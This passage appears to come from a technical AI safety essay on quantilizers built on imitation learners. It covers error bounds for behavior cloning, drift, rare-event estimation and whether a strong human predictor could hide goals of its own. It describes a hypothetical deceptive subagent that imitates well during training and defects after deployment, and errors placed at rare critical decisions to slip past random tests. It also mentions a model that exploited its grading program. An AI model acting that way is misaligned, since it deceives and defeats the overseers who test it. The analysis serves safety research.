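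A quantilizer built on a DAgger imitator favors high-scoring actions, so it would reach different states from the ones the developer asked people about. The developer would therefore have to collect states from the quantilizer itself. Asking people what they would do in those states is a little artificial, since they might never have reached them. Their answers can help the agent recover, but they don't make its earlier actions more like a person's.

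### When behavior cloning avoids the penalty

The T² result led many researchers to think that long tasks require much more data unless the imitator can consult an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that they often don't if the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss. Their proof directly bounds the chance that the imitator leaves the demonstrator's path, instead of adding up T separate error rates as the older argument does.

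Their method works because the logarithmic losses of the individual steps add up to −ln of the probability that the imitator gives to the whole sequence of actions. Minimizing the total therefore fits a distribution over trajectories. Suppose the developer chooses the imitator from K candidates, one of which matches the demonstrator perfectly. After n trajectories, with probability at least 1 − p,

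Σ(√M(τ) − √H(τ))² ≤ 2 ln(K/p)/n,

where the sum is over all possible trajectories τ. The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The length of the task doesn't appear on the right.

Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the imitator's expected total reward is at most 8B ln(2K/p)/n below the demonstrator's, where B is the range of the total reward. With K = 1,000,000 candidates, p = 0.01 and n = 10,000 trajectories, this limit is about 0.015B. If the reward for each step can be up to 1, B equals T, so the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T².

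This result mainly assumes that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator and that the number of candidates, K, does not grow with the length of the task, T. The second assumption is reasonable if the same network chooses the action at every step, as in a language model. If the developer trains a separate policy for each step, ln K grows with T and the T² penalty can return.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using trained agents as the demonstrators. They rescaled rewards so that tasks of different lengths were comparable. The imitators did no worse on longer tasks, and in BeamRider they did slightly better on them.

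Demonstrators whose behavior varies are harder to imitate. The imitator's shortfall in reward then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories, so if every step can earn a reward, a task ten times as long may need a hundred times as many trajectories. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general, even one that consults the demonstrator, although the shortfall is smaller when the demonstrator's choices have little effect on the total reward. This harder case applies to quantilizers, because a quantilizer has nothing to select from if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state.

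However, the cost bound can tolerate the errors behind this slow rate. They are mostly small errors in how often the imitator does common things, and the factor R already allows for those. For any R above 1, δ is at most R/(R − 1) times the squared Hellinger distance. With R = 2, this gives

δ ≤ 4 ln(K/p)/n

for whole trajectories of any length. With the same million candidates and 10,000 trajectories, δ is at most 0.0074. At q = 0.01, this adds up to 0.74C to the cost bound, which is nearly useless, but a million trajectories would reduce it to 0.0074C.

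Training a neural network amounts to choosing among far more than a million candidates. If ln(K/p) were a million, about one for each parameter of a small network, this argument would require 40 billion trajectories to bring δC/q down to 0.01C. The true δ could be much smaller, but the theorem wouldn't establish that.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for consistent demonstrators relies on the imitator choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator most of the time. An imitator can do this with chess moves or words, but its steering angle will almost always differ slightly from the human's.

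Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially. They constructed a family of control problems in which any suitably simple imitator has, in at least one problem, an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

min(1.05^T × e, cap).

The term e is an error that some imitator can achieve on the demonstrator's own states. The cap depends on how abruptly the imitator's actions can change. 1.05^T is about 131 at T = 100 steps and about 17,000 at T = 200.

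Imitation is hard in these control problems because the imitator doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. The problems otherwise look easy, since the demonstrator is smooth and always acts the same way in the same state, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two possible systems, each with its own expert, and give the imitator too little data to tell them apart. Each expert's actions keep its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert.

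The result covers imitators that are smooth and base each action only on the current state, with any randomness the same in every state. It applies to every training method that uses only recorded demonstrations, even if the method is given the cost. If the systems can be unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable for any imitator trained this way.

Several changes can avoid the problem in stable systems. The imitator can commit to a sequence of actions, which roboticists call action chunking, or use a diffusion policy, a generative model whose randomness can vary with the state. In a simulation of their hard example, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time did better still. But doing nothing or adding random noise eventually beat every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues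 also proved that ordinary behavior cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states.

Another approach is to round each action to one of a finite set, as many robot models based on language-model architectures do. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that the effect of this rounding grows only polynomially with the task's length if two conditions hold. Disturbances must die away, at least with high probability, and the rounded policy must be smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that a small change in the state rarely changes the chosen action by more than a small amount. If the policy is smooth only in the ordinary sense, the error can still grow exponentially.

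The rounding method also matters. Dividing the range into fixed bins limits the error for every action. A learned rounding scheme may have a small average error on the demonstrator's actions but still break the smoothness condition, which can lead to large losses. Cao and Xie add that more data doesn't remove the rounding error, because the agent takes the rounded action and the demonstrator took the original.

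A quantilizer's cost bound is meaningless if the human and the imitator each choose a single, slightly different angle, because the likelihood ratio is then infinite and δ is 1. Rounding the angles can make the ratio finite, as can variation in the human's own steering. A designer who rounds must also show that the rounded action is about as safe as the one the person would have taken.

### Likelihood ratios over many steps

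The likelihood ratio of a trajectory is the product of the ratios of its actions:

M(τ)/H(τ) = M(a₁|s₁)/H(a₁|s₁) × … × M(a_T|s_T)/H(a_T|s_T).

The environment's response probabilities are the same for the human and the imitator, so they cancel out of the trajectory's ratio. If no action's ratio exceeds r, the trajectory's ratio over T steps is at most r^T. If the imitator never overstates an action's probability by more than 5%, the bound is R = 1.05 for one step but about 131 for 100 steps. To keep R at 2 over 100 steps, the ratio at each step must stay below about 1.007.

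The worst case can be very unlikely, though. Suppose people choose between two options with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the imitator chooses the first option 52.5% of the time. The ratio of the imitator's probability to the human probability is 1.05 for the first option and 0.95 for the second, so only a trajectory that always takes the first option reaches a ratio of 131. The next table gives the smallest δ for several values of R.

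| R | Smallest δ over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.0000004 |
| 131.6 | 0 |

With R = 10 and q = 0.01, δ adds 0.00004C to the bound. So a small, steady bias among things people often do is much less dangerous than you would expect from the product of the ratios.

If the imitator gives actions that people never take a total probability of 0.00001 at each step, about 1% of its 1,000-step trajectories contain at least one such action. If those trajectories score best, a quantilizer that chooses once among whole trajectories with q = 0.01 follows one of them 99.5% of the time. Increasing R doesn't help.

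### Selecting at every step or once

When an agent selects separately at each step, the effect of selection compounds over the task, as imitation errors do. If it keeps the top half of the actions at each of 20 steps, it can make a trajectory 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as it is under the base distribution.

Suppose a trader makes a cautious or an aggressive choice each day, with equal probability, and the firm fails only if all 20 choices are aggressive. With the trader, the firm fails in about one in a million 20-day runs. If aggressive choices always score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each step makes one every day, so the firm always fails, even though the trader makes each of those choices half the time.

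The table compares this with a single selection over complete 20-step trajectories. The last column assumes an imitator whose likelihood ratio is at most 1.05 at each step.

| How the agent selects | Largest cost multiplier with true human probabilities | With imitation error |
|---|---|---|
| At each step, q = 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 2,800,000 |
| At each step, q = 0.9 | 8.2 | 22 |
| Once, q = 0.5 | 2 | 5.3 |
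| Once, q = 0.01 | 100 | 265 |

To hold the multiplier at 100 over 20 steps, an agent that selects at every step has to keep the top 79% of actions each time. Over 100 steps, it has to keep the top 95.5%.

The multiplier doesn't build up like this when the steps are independent and the total cost is the sum of their separate costs. In that case, selecting at each step multiplies the total by at most 1/q. Taylor analyzed a sequence of independent games of this kind. The trader's risk is different because it depends on the whole series of choices.

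Selecting once gives a better guarantee but is harder. To choose the best of 100 complete trajectories, the agent has to predict how the environment would respond to each, and prediction errors can make a bad plan score well. The agent also can't control chance events, so the highest-scoring trajectory may only have been lucky. The designer therefore has to rank plans or policies by their expected results. The agent should select a policy, which specifies what to do in each state, because it couldn't react to surprises if it committed to a fixed list of actions.

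### Quantilal control

Kosoy's quantilal control plans over many steps without multiplying a separate factor for each step. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer supplies a score for each state and a reference policy, such as an imitator. An unknown, nonnegative penalty on each state represents the hidden cost.

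Kosoy's agent prepares for the worst penalty that would cost the reference policy no more than 1 on average. Let Z(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The agent then maximizes

average score − η × the largest value of Z_agent(s)/Z_reference(s),

where η sets how much weight it gives to hidden costs. The ratio appears because the worst penalty puts all the harm on the state the agent visits most disproportionately. If k is the largest ratio, the agent's expected penalty is at most k times the reference policy's, so k does the job of 1/q.

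The agent can't divide its time among the states however it likes, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. If it could, this would reduce to ordinary quantilization over states. The best policy may need to randomize, but with this kind of discounting it can choose actions based only on the current state.

A follow-up post, *computing an exact quantilal policy*, turns the problem into a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. These shares must be consistent with how the environment behaves, and must be zero in any state the reference policy never visits. The algorithm then recovers the policy by dividing each action's share by the total for its state. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the model.

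The guarantee depends on how the designer defines a state. In the trading example, if a state records only the latest choice, an agent that is always aggressive visits the aggressive state twice as often as the trader, so k is only 2. But a failure that requires 20 aggressive choices in a row can't be represented as a penalty on these states, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the state also records how many aggressive choices came before, the agent reaches the final state a million times more often than the trader does, and the formula penalizes the policy heavily for this.

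Kosoy also assumes that the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state. This is realistic for a small, well-understood system, but much less so for office work or conversation. If a state is a text of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ states, far too many for the linear program.

If an imitator replaces people and its shares of time satisfy the condition with R and δ, the agent's expected cost is at most k(R × human expected cost + δC), where C is the largest penalty in any state. Drift increases δ, which now includes the time the imitator spends in states people never reach. With a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps and no recovery, the imitator spends about 5% of its time in such states. If it always recovers within three steps, this falls to about 0.3%. An imitator that has learned to recover can therefore support a much better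 bound, even if it makes as many initial mistakes.

### Drift in language models

A language model writes each word after reading its own earlier words, so it can drift as the kart did. Foster and colleagues also tested a simplified text-generation task. The imitator's performance was largely independent of text length, as their theory predicts, but the results were less clear-cut than in the control tasks.

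The silent teacher is an example of drift in a conversation, because a few blank turns were enough to make Mixtral predict more of them. The gap that Cao, Valiant and Liang measured between base models' output and human text is also consistent with drift, but a model that made the same small errors at every word, without drifting, would show a gap too. A gap that widened through a text would be better evidence that errors were accumulating.

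The shopping studies restart from a real person's history at each step, so their scores could be used to bound drift only through the per-step error ε, which gives a bound of Tε over T steps. With a total variation distance of 0.12 per step, close to the best result for survey answers, this bound exceeds 1 at nine steps and becomes useless, because total variation distance is never greater than 1.

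## Whether a strong predictor of humans could pursue goals of its own

The imitation errors described so far come from limited data, limited models or drift, and an imitator can make all of them without having any goal. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a very good predictor of people might contain something that pursues goals, and that the predictor's errors might serve those goals.

The worry that a strong predictor of humans could pursue its own goals combines three claims that need different answers. A model has to represent planning to predict people who plan. A model that predicts text may be predicting an AI author instead of a person. And training might produce a network that has its own aims and predicts people accurately until deviating would serve those aims.

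### Predicting people who plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that it can take more intelligence to predict a person's text than to write it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its primes. The person who made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. He also argues that an actress who can predict exactly which errors you will make, and then plays you on stage, is not as error-prone as you are.

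A model that can't factor is the more immediate problem for a quantilizer. It would write wrong factors, just as the earlier model filled in Sudoku grids wrongly. A more capable predictor would assign less spurious probability mass.

Several commenters accept that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Some object to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human, since being a human has no fixed ceiling either. They also point out that the task developers set for a network doesn't determine what the network becomes. According to one reviewer, Yudkowsky defended only a weaker claim in the comments, that being a human is not enough to solve the training task.

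None of this implies that the predictor has goals. In another 2023 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that a system able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning must have that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter consider whether a planning routine inside such a system would try to take control of people. They note that the routine needs information about the goal, the available actions and what those actions do. If it works out which keystrokes would send emails and use a bank account to get computers manufactured, the result is a list of keystrokes in the computer's memory. No computers get made unless something sends the emails.

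This reply is weaker for a quantilizer than for a model that only predicts, because a quantilizer carries out the plans its imitator produces. But if those plans are the ones people would have written, with the same probabilities, the likelihood ratio M(a)/H(a) is still 1 and the cost bound is unaffected. The ability to plan does increase the harm a spurious plan could do, because a capable model's plan is more likely to work.

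### Predicting an author who is not a person

A language model learns to predict whatever is likely to appear in its training data, whoever wrote it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects the data to a camera. A prompt specifies only what the camera shows, not what is true, and the model infers what kind of world would produce that view. If the prompt describes the author as a good person, the model's prediction has to account for everyone whose writing might follow that description, including a dishonest AI. A web address that points to a trusted publisher doesn't solve this, because it is another observation that somebody could have faked.

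The designer may not notice that the predicted author has changed. Suppose the designer describes the start of a research project in the prompt and asks for the results a year later. The model has to infer what happened during the year, and one possibility is that the researchers gave the work to an AI.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that non-human authors become more likely as a quantilizer selects rarer samples. For example, suppose an imitator writes one plan in 10,000 as an AI would, and the rest as people would. The human plans' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI plans' scores have the same spread but average 3 points higher.

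| q | Share of the quantilizer's plans written as an AI would |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 4.6% |
| 0.0001 | 22% |
| 0.00001 | 66% |

The usual cap limits the share of AI plans to 0.0001/q, which is no limit once q falls to 0.0001. Scoring plans more accurately wouldn't help, because the AI plans really are better at the task. A demanding prompt has a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which makes it riskier to rely on what the model simulates. They propose conditioning the model carefully so that it predicts people and not harmful AIs.

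One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a more gradual approach, in which the designer asks only for the work of a pretty good biologist and keeps training the model on its own output, so that its standard for pretty good work slowly rises. The post's author thought this might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to AI-like writing, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from a median human to a very dangerous model.

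Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator that starts to treat its own output as the early chapters of a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They reply that the story would be one a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world. The text would describe the fictional takeover only at a high level, and carrying out its instructions in the real world would achieve nothing. This reply is good for an imitator trained only on human writing, but weaker if some of the training text came from AI systems that can plan better than human authors.

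Web text collected since late 2022 includes a growing amount of text written by language models, often unlabeled. An imitator could match such data perfectly and still give a quantilizer actions that no person would take, because its likelihood ratio would be 1 relative to the data but not relative to people. Training on this text can also give the imitator traits of the model that wrote it, even if a reader wouldn't notice them in the text. In experiments from 2025, researchers gave one language model a preference and had it write data that didn't mention it. A second model, built from the same starting model and trained on that data, tended to acquire the preference. A designer can reduce both problems by using older text or text with known human authors, but this leaves less data.

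### Agents inside a universal predictor

Solomonoff induction, the idealized predictor behind Theorem 1, gives shorter programs more weight. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some short programs might contain agents who try to influence the induction's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument using the example of predicting what a person will type next.

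One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the person. The second program takes far longer to run, but Solomonoff induction ignores running time, and the program might be shorter because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the present Earth. A third program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output whatever those inhabitants transmit.

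If the other universe has simple laws, its inhabitants could work out that their behavior affects somebody's predictions. They would then have a reason to send accurate predictions for a long time, so that their program keeps its weight, and then to send a false one when an important decision depends on it.

Xu estimates that specifying a universe with such agents would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He bases this on the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that a very short program can run. The observations that lead up to an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes, so any program that predicts them must be about that long. Specifying the extra universe would add little to the program's length.

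One objection is that a program that predicts well and then switches must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the agents decide on it for their own reasons. In the proof of Theorem 1, the switch is written into the program and requires at most Δ extra bits.

Cohen and Hutter reply that there is always a shorter explanation. In Christiano's account, the agents pick an important world at random and transmit what happens there. A program could pick the world at random from the same distribution without the agents. Both programs must also specify where in that world the data come from, so including the agents doesn't make that part shorter. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with agents were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. They also note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly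 correct for the AI systems people end up building.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why one skeptic came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a computer on an inhabited planet. The data could equally come from inside a star, and a program that models our universe directly needs extra bits to rule this out. Agents who want to influence decisions would look only at places with decision makers, so their program doesn't need most of those extra bits.

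Wyeth still guesses that the problem won't arise in practice. For it to arise, the other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing universes they will never visit. Whenever an important moment passes without interference, programs that predicted interference lose weight.

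*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, which acts as the programming language. Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to the approximations that a real system would have to use.

### Learned optimization in a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and four coauthors, raises a more direct concern for someone building an imitator. It argues that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal can differ from the one the developers trained it on. The paper's examples involve agents trained with rewards, but Cohen and Hutter restate the argument to cover imitation.

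Suppose two networks fit the human records equally well. The first simulates what the person would do and reports the result. The second contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent works out that it is in training and that imitating poorly would change its parameters, so it imitates well during training and pursues its goal once developers deploy the network.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that the subagent has no reason to believe that its choices affect the outside world, or that it survives from one parameter update to the next. It survives training only because it helps to predict the next human action, and to do that it can treat its world as one short computation that ends when the prediction comes out. It would know a lot about the outside world, since it has to predict people who live there, but in training it never observes its own choices affecting that world. A subagent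 with these beliefs would need extra machinery that doesn't improve prediction.

Cohen and Hutter use the same reasoning against a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky. He suggested that a good predictor must decide what to pay attention to, and that the part that decides this might seize resources in order to predict better. They answer that this part needs to understand only how its choices affect the current computation, so it would have no reason to look for ways to affect the world through faults in the hardware.

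Their second reply is that the subagent could not protect itself. A network that imitates well must contain a part that computes what the person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so further training should gradually remove the subagent or turn it to something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If the subagent and the imitating part share parameters, it is harder to show that the subagent would disappear.

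These replies are strongest for a network trained only to predict, one action at a time. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) reach a compatible conclusion, calling prediction the easiest case they know of for giving a network the intended goal, because the objective is so simple. The goal they intend is to make each prediction as accurate as possible, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. But they still list a deceptive, power-seeking agent among the things a language model might turn out to be. They add that if developers know only that they trained a model on prediction, it could do anything in situations unlike its training data.

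Both networks predict the training data well, so which one training finds depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that make it favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A contributor to *how likely are malign priors over objectives* describes these biases as confusing and poorly understood.

Cohen and Hutter also put the burden of proof on those who predict disaster, because imitation training pushes a network toward behavior that nobody could distinguish from a person's. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. This is weaker support than it seems, because no one has ever had a realistic opportunity to do so, and we can't tell from history what people would do with one. They add that very few people who gained such power would accept human extinction. That supports their conclusion, which is about extinction, but a cost bound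 also has to cover fraud, sabotage and other harms that people do cause.

### Why a small average error gives little comfort

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a guarantee on total prediction error rules out a predictor with its own aims. The guarantee is easy to derive for a Bayesian imitator. If it starts by giving a correct model of the person the weight w, then for any sequence of human actions

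M(sequence) ≥ w × H(sequence),

so its forward KL, added up over all decisions, is at most ln(1/w). For a model that takes 100 bits to describe, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit is 69 nats. Over a billion decisions, the average is below 0.0000001 nats.

One commenter took this kind of guarantee as a reason to trust the predictor. Another replied that a predictor with goals could satisfy it by choosing carefully when to be wrong. An imitator that gives 99% of its probability to something the person would never do adds only 4.6 nats to the total, so a limit of 69 nats (100 bits) allows 15 such decisions. A realistic model of a person would take far more than 100 bits, so the limit would be higher and allow many more.

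The timing of the errors matters because some decisions have higher stakes than others. Suppose an imitator makes 10 million decisions, and a harmful action has a cost of 1 at all but 10 critical decisions, where its cost is a million. People never take the harmful actions. In both rows of the table, the imitator takes them at an average of one in a million decisions. The last column assumes that harmful actions score best and that the quantilizer selects separately at each decision.

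| Where the errors fall | Chance of harm at an ordinary decision | Chance of harm at a critical decision | Expected total cost of the imitator | Expected total cost of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Only at critical decisions | 0 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The average δ is 0.000001 in both rows, but the imitator's cost is 500,000 times higher in the second. Selection raises the cost of evenly spread errors a hundredfold, and the designer can reduce that increase by raising q. Selection doesn't change the cost of errors at the critical decisions, because the imitator already takes the harmful action there every time, so even a quantilizer with q = 1 would have a cost of 10 million.

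The cost bound is still mathematically correct in the second row. But the designer has to use the highest cost of any decision as C, and the error term then allows an imitator with this average δ to cost 10 million. The designer might reasonably argue that ordinary errors are unrelated to the stakes, so the total should be much closer to 20. That argument fails if the imitator makes its errors where they most help its own goals. A random test of 1,000 decisions would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a critical one.

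An imitator with its own aims wouldn't need to produce a harmful plan every time, even at the critical decisions. If it could predict that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would select from its output, giving a harmful, top-scoring plan a probability of 1% would be enough for the quantilizer to choose it. A designer who sampled from the imitator directly would see the plan only about once in a hundred tries.

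All of this requires an imitator that can identify which decisions matter and how its output will be used. A weak model's errors can also cluster at critical decisions, because such decisions are often unusual, but only by accident, and the errors wouldn't consistently serve one goal.

### Planted objectives and unplanned ones

Most of the direct evidence on hidden objectives comes from language models that researchers trained to have one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted an objective in a model and challenged other teams to find it, and most did. Such experiments show that a network can have an objective that isn't apparent in ordinary use, and they help researchers develop detection methods. They are not evidence that training on prediction produces such objectives, because the researchers planted the objectives themselves.

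Some models have developed unwanted aims that nobody planted, mainly models trained with rewards. One example is the language model described earlier, which learned to exploit its grading program. Rewards push a network to choose actions for their effects, which prediction alone does not do, according to Cohen and Hutter. This is another reason to build a quantilizer on a base model, although a base model trained on recent web text may still predict text whose authors are not people.

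## Testing rare-action probabilities against human data

A designer can check whether an imitator M gives a rare action the wrong probability by comparing M's actions with people's, whatever the cause of the error. In the earlier example, with q = 0.01 and a maximum cost of 1, a designer who wants a cost bound of about 0.01 must show that δ is at most about 0.0001. A test for one kind of situation could go as follows.

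1. Choose the human distribution H, the score and q, and set aside human records that the imitator never trained on.
2. Define classes of actions, such as "pays into an account that isn't on the invoice", before looking at those records.
3. Draw at least 30,000 actions from the imitator and count each class. Use rare-event methods for classes too rare to count.
4. Count the same classes in at least 30,000 human records, or 76,000 if there are 100 classes to compare.
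5. Train a classifier to find differences that the classes miss, and test it on about 67,000 new actions from each source.
6. Review at least 300 actions that the quantilizer selects. Then compare about 6,000 of them with as many human actions, which is enough to catch a spurious class that makes up 5% of the selected actions.

### Estimating rare probabilities in the imitator

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a designer can compute M for one exact plan. But a class such as "plans that involve a bribe" covers too many wordings to add up, so the designer has to estimate its probability by sampling. If the class has a probability of 0.0001, it will appear about three times in 30,000 samples. An estimate accurate to about 10% takes roughly 100 appearances, or a million samples.

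Importance sampling needs far fewer samples than sampling directly from M. The designer samples from an altered model that takes the rare action more often, then weights each occurrence by its probability under M divided by its probability under the altered model. Suppose the altered model proposes a bribe 10% of the time, and each plan containing a bribe is 1,000 times as probable under the altered model as under M. The estimated probability of a bribe under M is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and 500 samples from the altered model contain about 50 bribes, compared with an expected 0.05 in 500 samples from M.

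Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to chat models that sometimes answer harmful requests. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. They also report some much lower probabilities, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², which they couldn't confirm with the 10,000 ordinary samples they drew per request.

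The same experiments show why testing one situation is not enough. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one harmful request was 0.0000009, but it rose to 0.19 for a reworded version with much the same meaning. An imitator's probabilities for rare actions could be just as sensitive to how someone words a task.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare-event probabilities without altering the model. They pause generation at intervals, copy the partial texts that seem most likely to lead to the rare event, drop some of the others, and weight the texts so that the estimate stays unbiased. In one test, they estimated the probability that a small model would write a toxic story, which is about 0.0000124. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the method averaged 0.0000125 over 40 runs, but the standard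 deviation between runs was 0.0000207, so a designer who ran it once could easily get an estimate several times too high or too low. This version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but one that used only the toxicity score to choose which texts to copy was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

Liu and colleagues' method lets a designer reuse existing samples after recognizing a new kind of harm. When they widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, the estimates from their original samples had errors of a few percent in most cases. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition underestimated the probability of the widest class by about 60%.

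*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines a different question, how often a random input triggers a given output. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two or four layers, which always output their most probable next token. They picked target tokens that random inputs produce with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured these probabilities with more than four billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

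Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no such input. It splits the activations from each ordinary run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, so n runs provide n² artificial examples. Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

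That ranking depended on a correction that a designer could not make without knowing the true probabilities. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate them. Their own method moves through the activations in stages, each closer to producing the token, and multiplies the fractions that reach each stage. For example, five stages that each pass 10% would give an estimate of 0.00001. This method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

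Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate M's probability of a rare action depends on what the designer wants to show. An overestimate is cautious if the aim is to show that δ is small, but it can produce a false difference if the aim is to show that M takes the action more often than people do.

### Forecasting the worst situations

An imitator might give fraud a tiny probability in most situations and a large one in a few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability of an unwanted output in a much larger set. They found that if p is the probability of that output for a given prompt, −ln p for the worst prompts falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. They therefore fit a straight line on log-log axes to the ten prompts with the highest p and extend it to the larger set.

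Suppose the imitator's chance of fraud, p, is at least 0.000001 in one situation in 100 and at least 0.0001 in one in 1,000. From the first case to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of situations, p is about 0.002 in the worst of 10,000 situations and about 0.017 in the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 harmful requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of 10. Across all the sizes they tested for this kind of risk, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They assumed that the test prompts came from the same distribution as the later ones.

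Even then, a small test set can lack a rare kind of prompt that is common enough to appear later. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic. It underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models. They then trained models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error 14-fold in one experiment and about 60-fold in another. Such training would change an imitator's probabilities, so the designer would have to compare the imitator with people again afterward.

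### Counting human actions

If people take an action with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So if nobody takes the action in n observations, the designer can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If M gives a class of actions a probability of 0.0001, about 30,000 human observations without a case are enough to show that M overweights the class. Showing that M overweights it more than twofold would take about 60,000 observations without a case. The next table gives the limits for other counts in 30,000 observations, treating M's probability of 0.0001 as exact. Each limit separately has 95% confidence.

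| Times people took the action | Lower limit on H | Upper limit on H | M/H is at least | M/H is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00010 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.0000017 | 0.00016 | 0.63 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.000027 | 0.00026 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.00018 | 0.00057 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The cost bound needs an upper limit on M/H, and therefore a lower limit on H. If an action never appears in the human records, they give no lower limit on H above zero, so we can't put an upper limit on M/H however many records we collect. Even if M and H are both 0.0001, showing that M/H is at most 2 takes about nine instances of humans taking the action, which would typically require 90,000 observations.

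The designer can instead include the uncertified actions in δ by pooling every class that never appears in the human records. If none of 30,000 new imitator samples falls into the pool, M gives the whole pool a probability of at most 0.0001. A cost bound of 0.001 needs a δ of 0.000008, and showing that would take about 375,000 samples with none in the pool.

This works only if the classes are broad enough. If 3% of human business plans belong to classes that are new to the records, even a perfect imitator will put 3% of its samples in the pool, and the cost bound will be useless at q = 0.01. But if a class is too broad, it can include both harmless and fraudulent payments without distinguishing them.

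Comparing many classes also increases the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance at 5% for 100 classes, the designer can allow each class a 0.05% chance. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 7.6, which is why the fourth step needs 76,000 records.

Repeated observations of the same people provide less evidence than these figures suggest. Suppose one person in 100 would take bribes at every opportunity. A group of 30 people has a 74% chance of including no such person, so 30,000 records of their decisions might contain no bribes even though the population rate is 1%.

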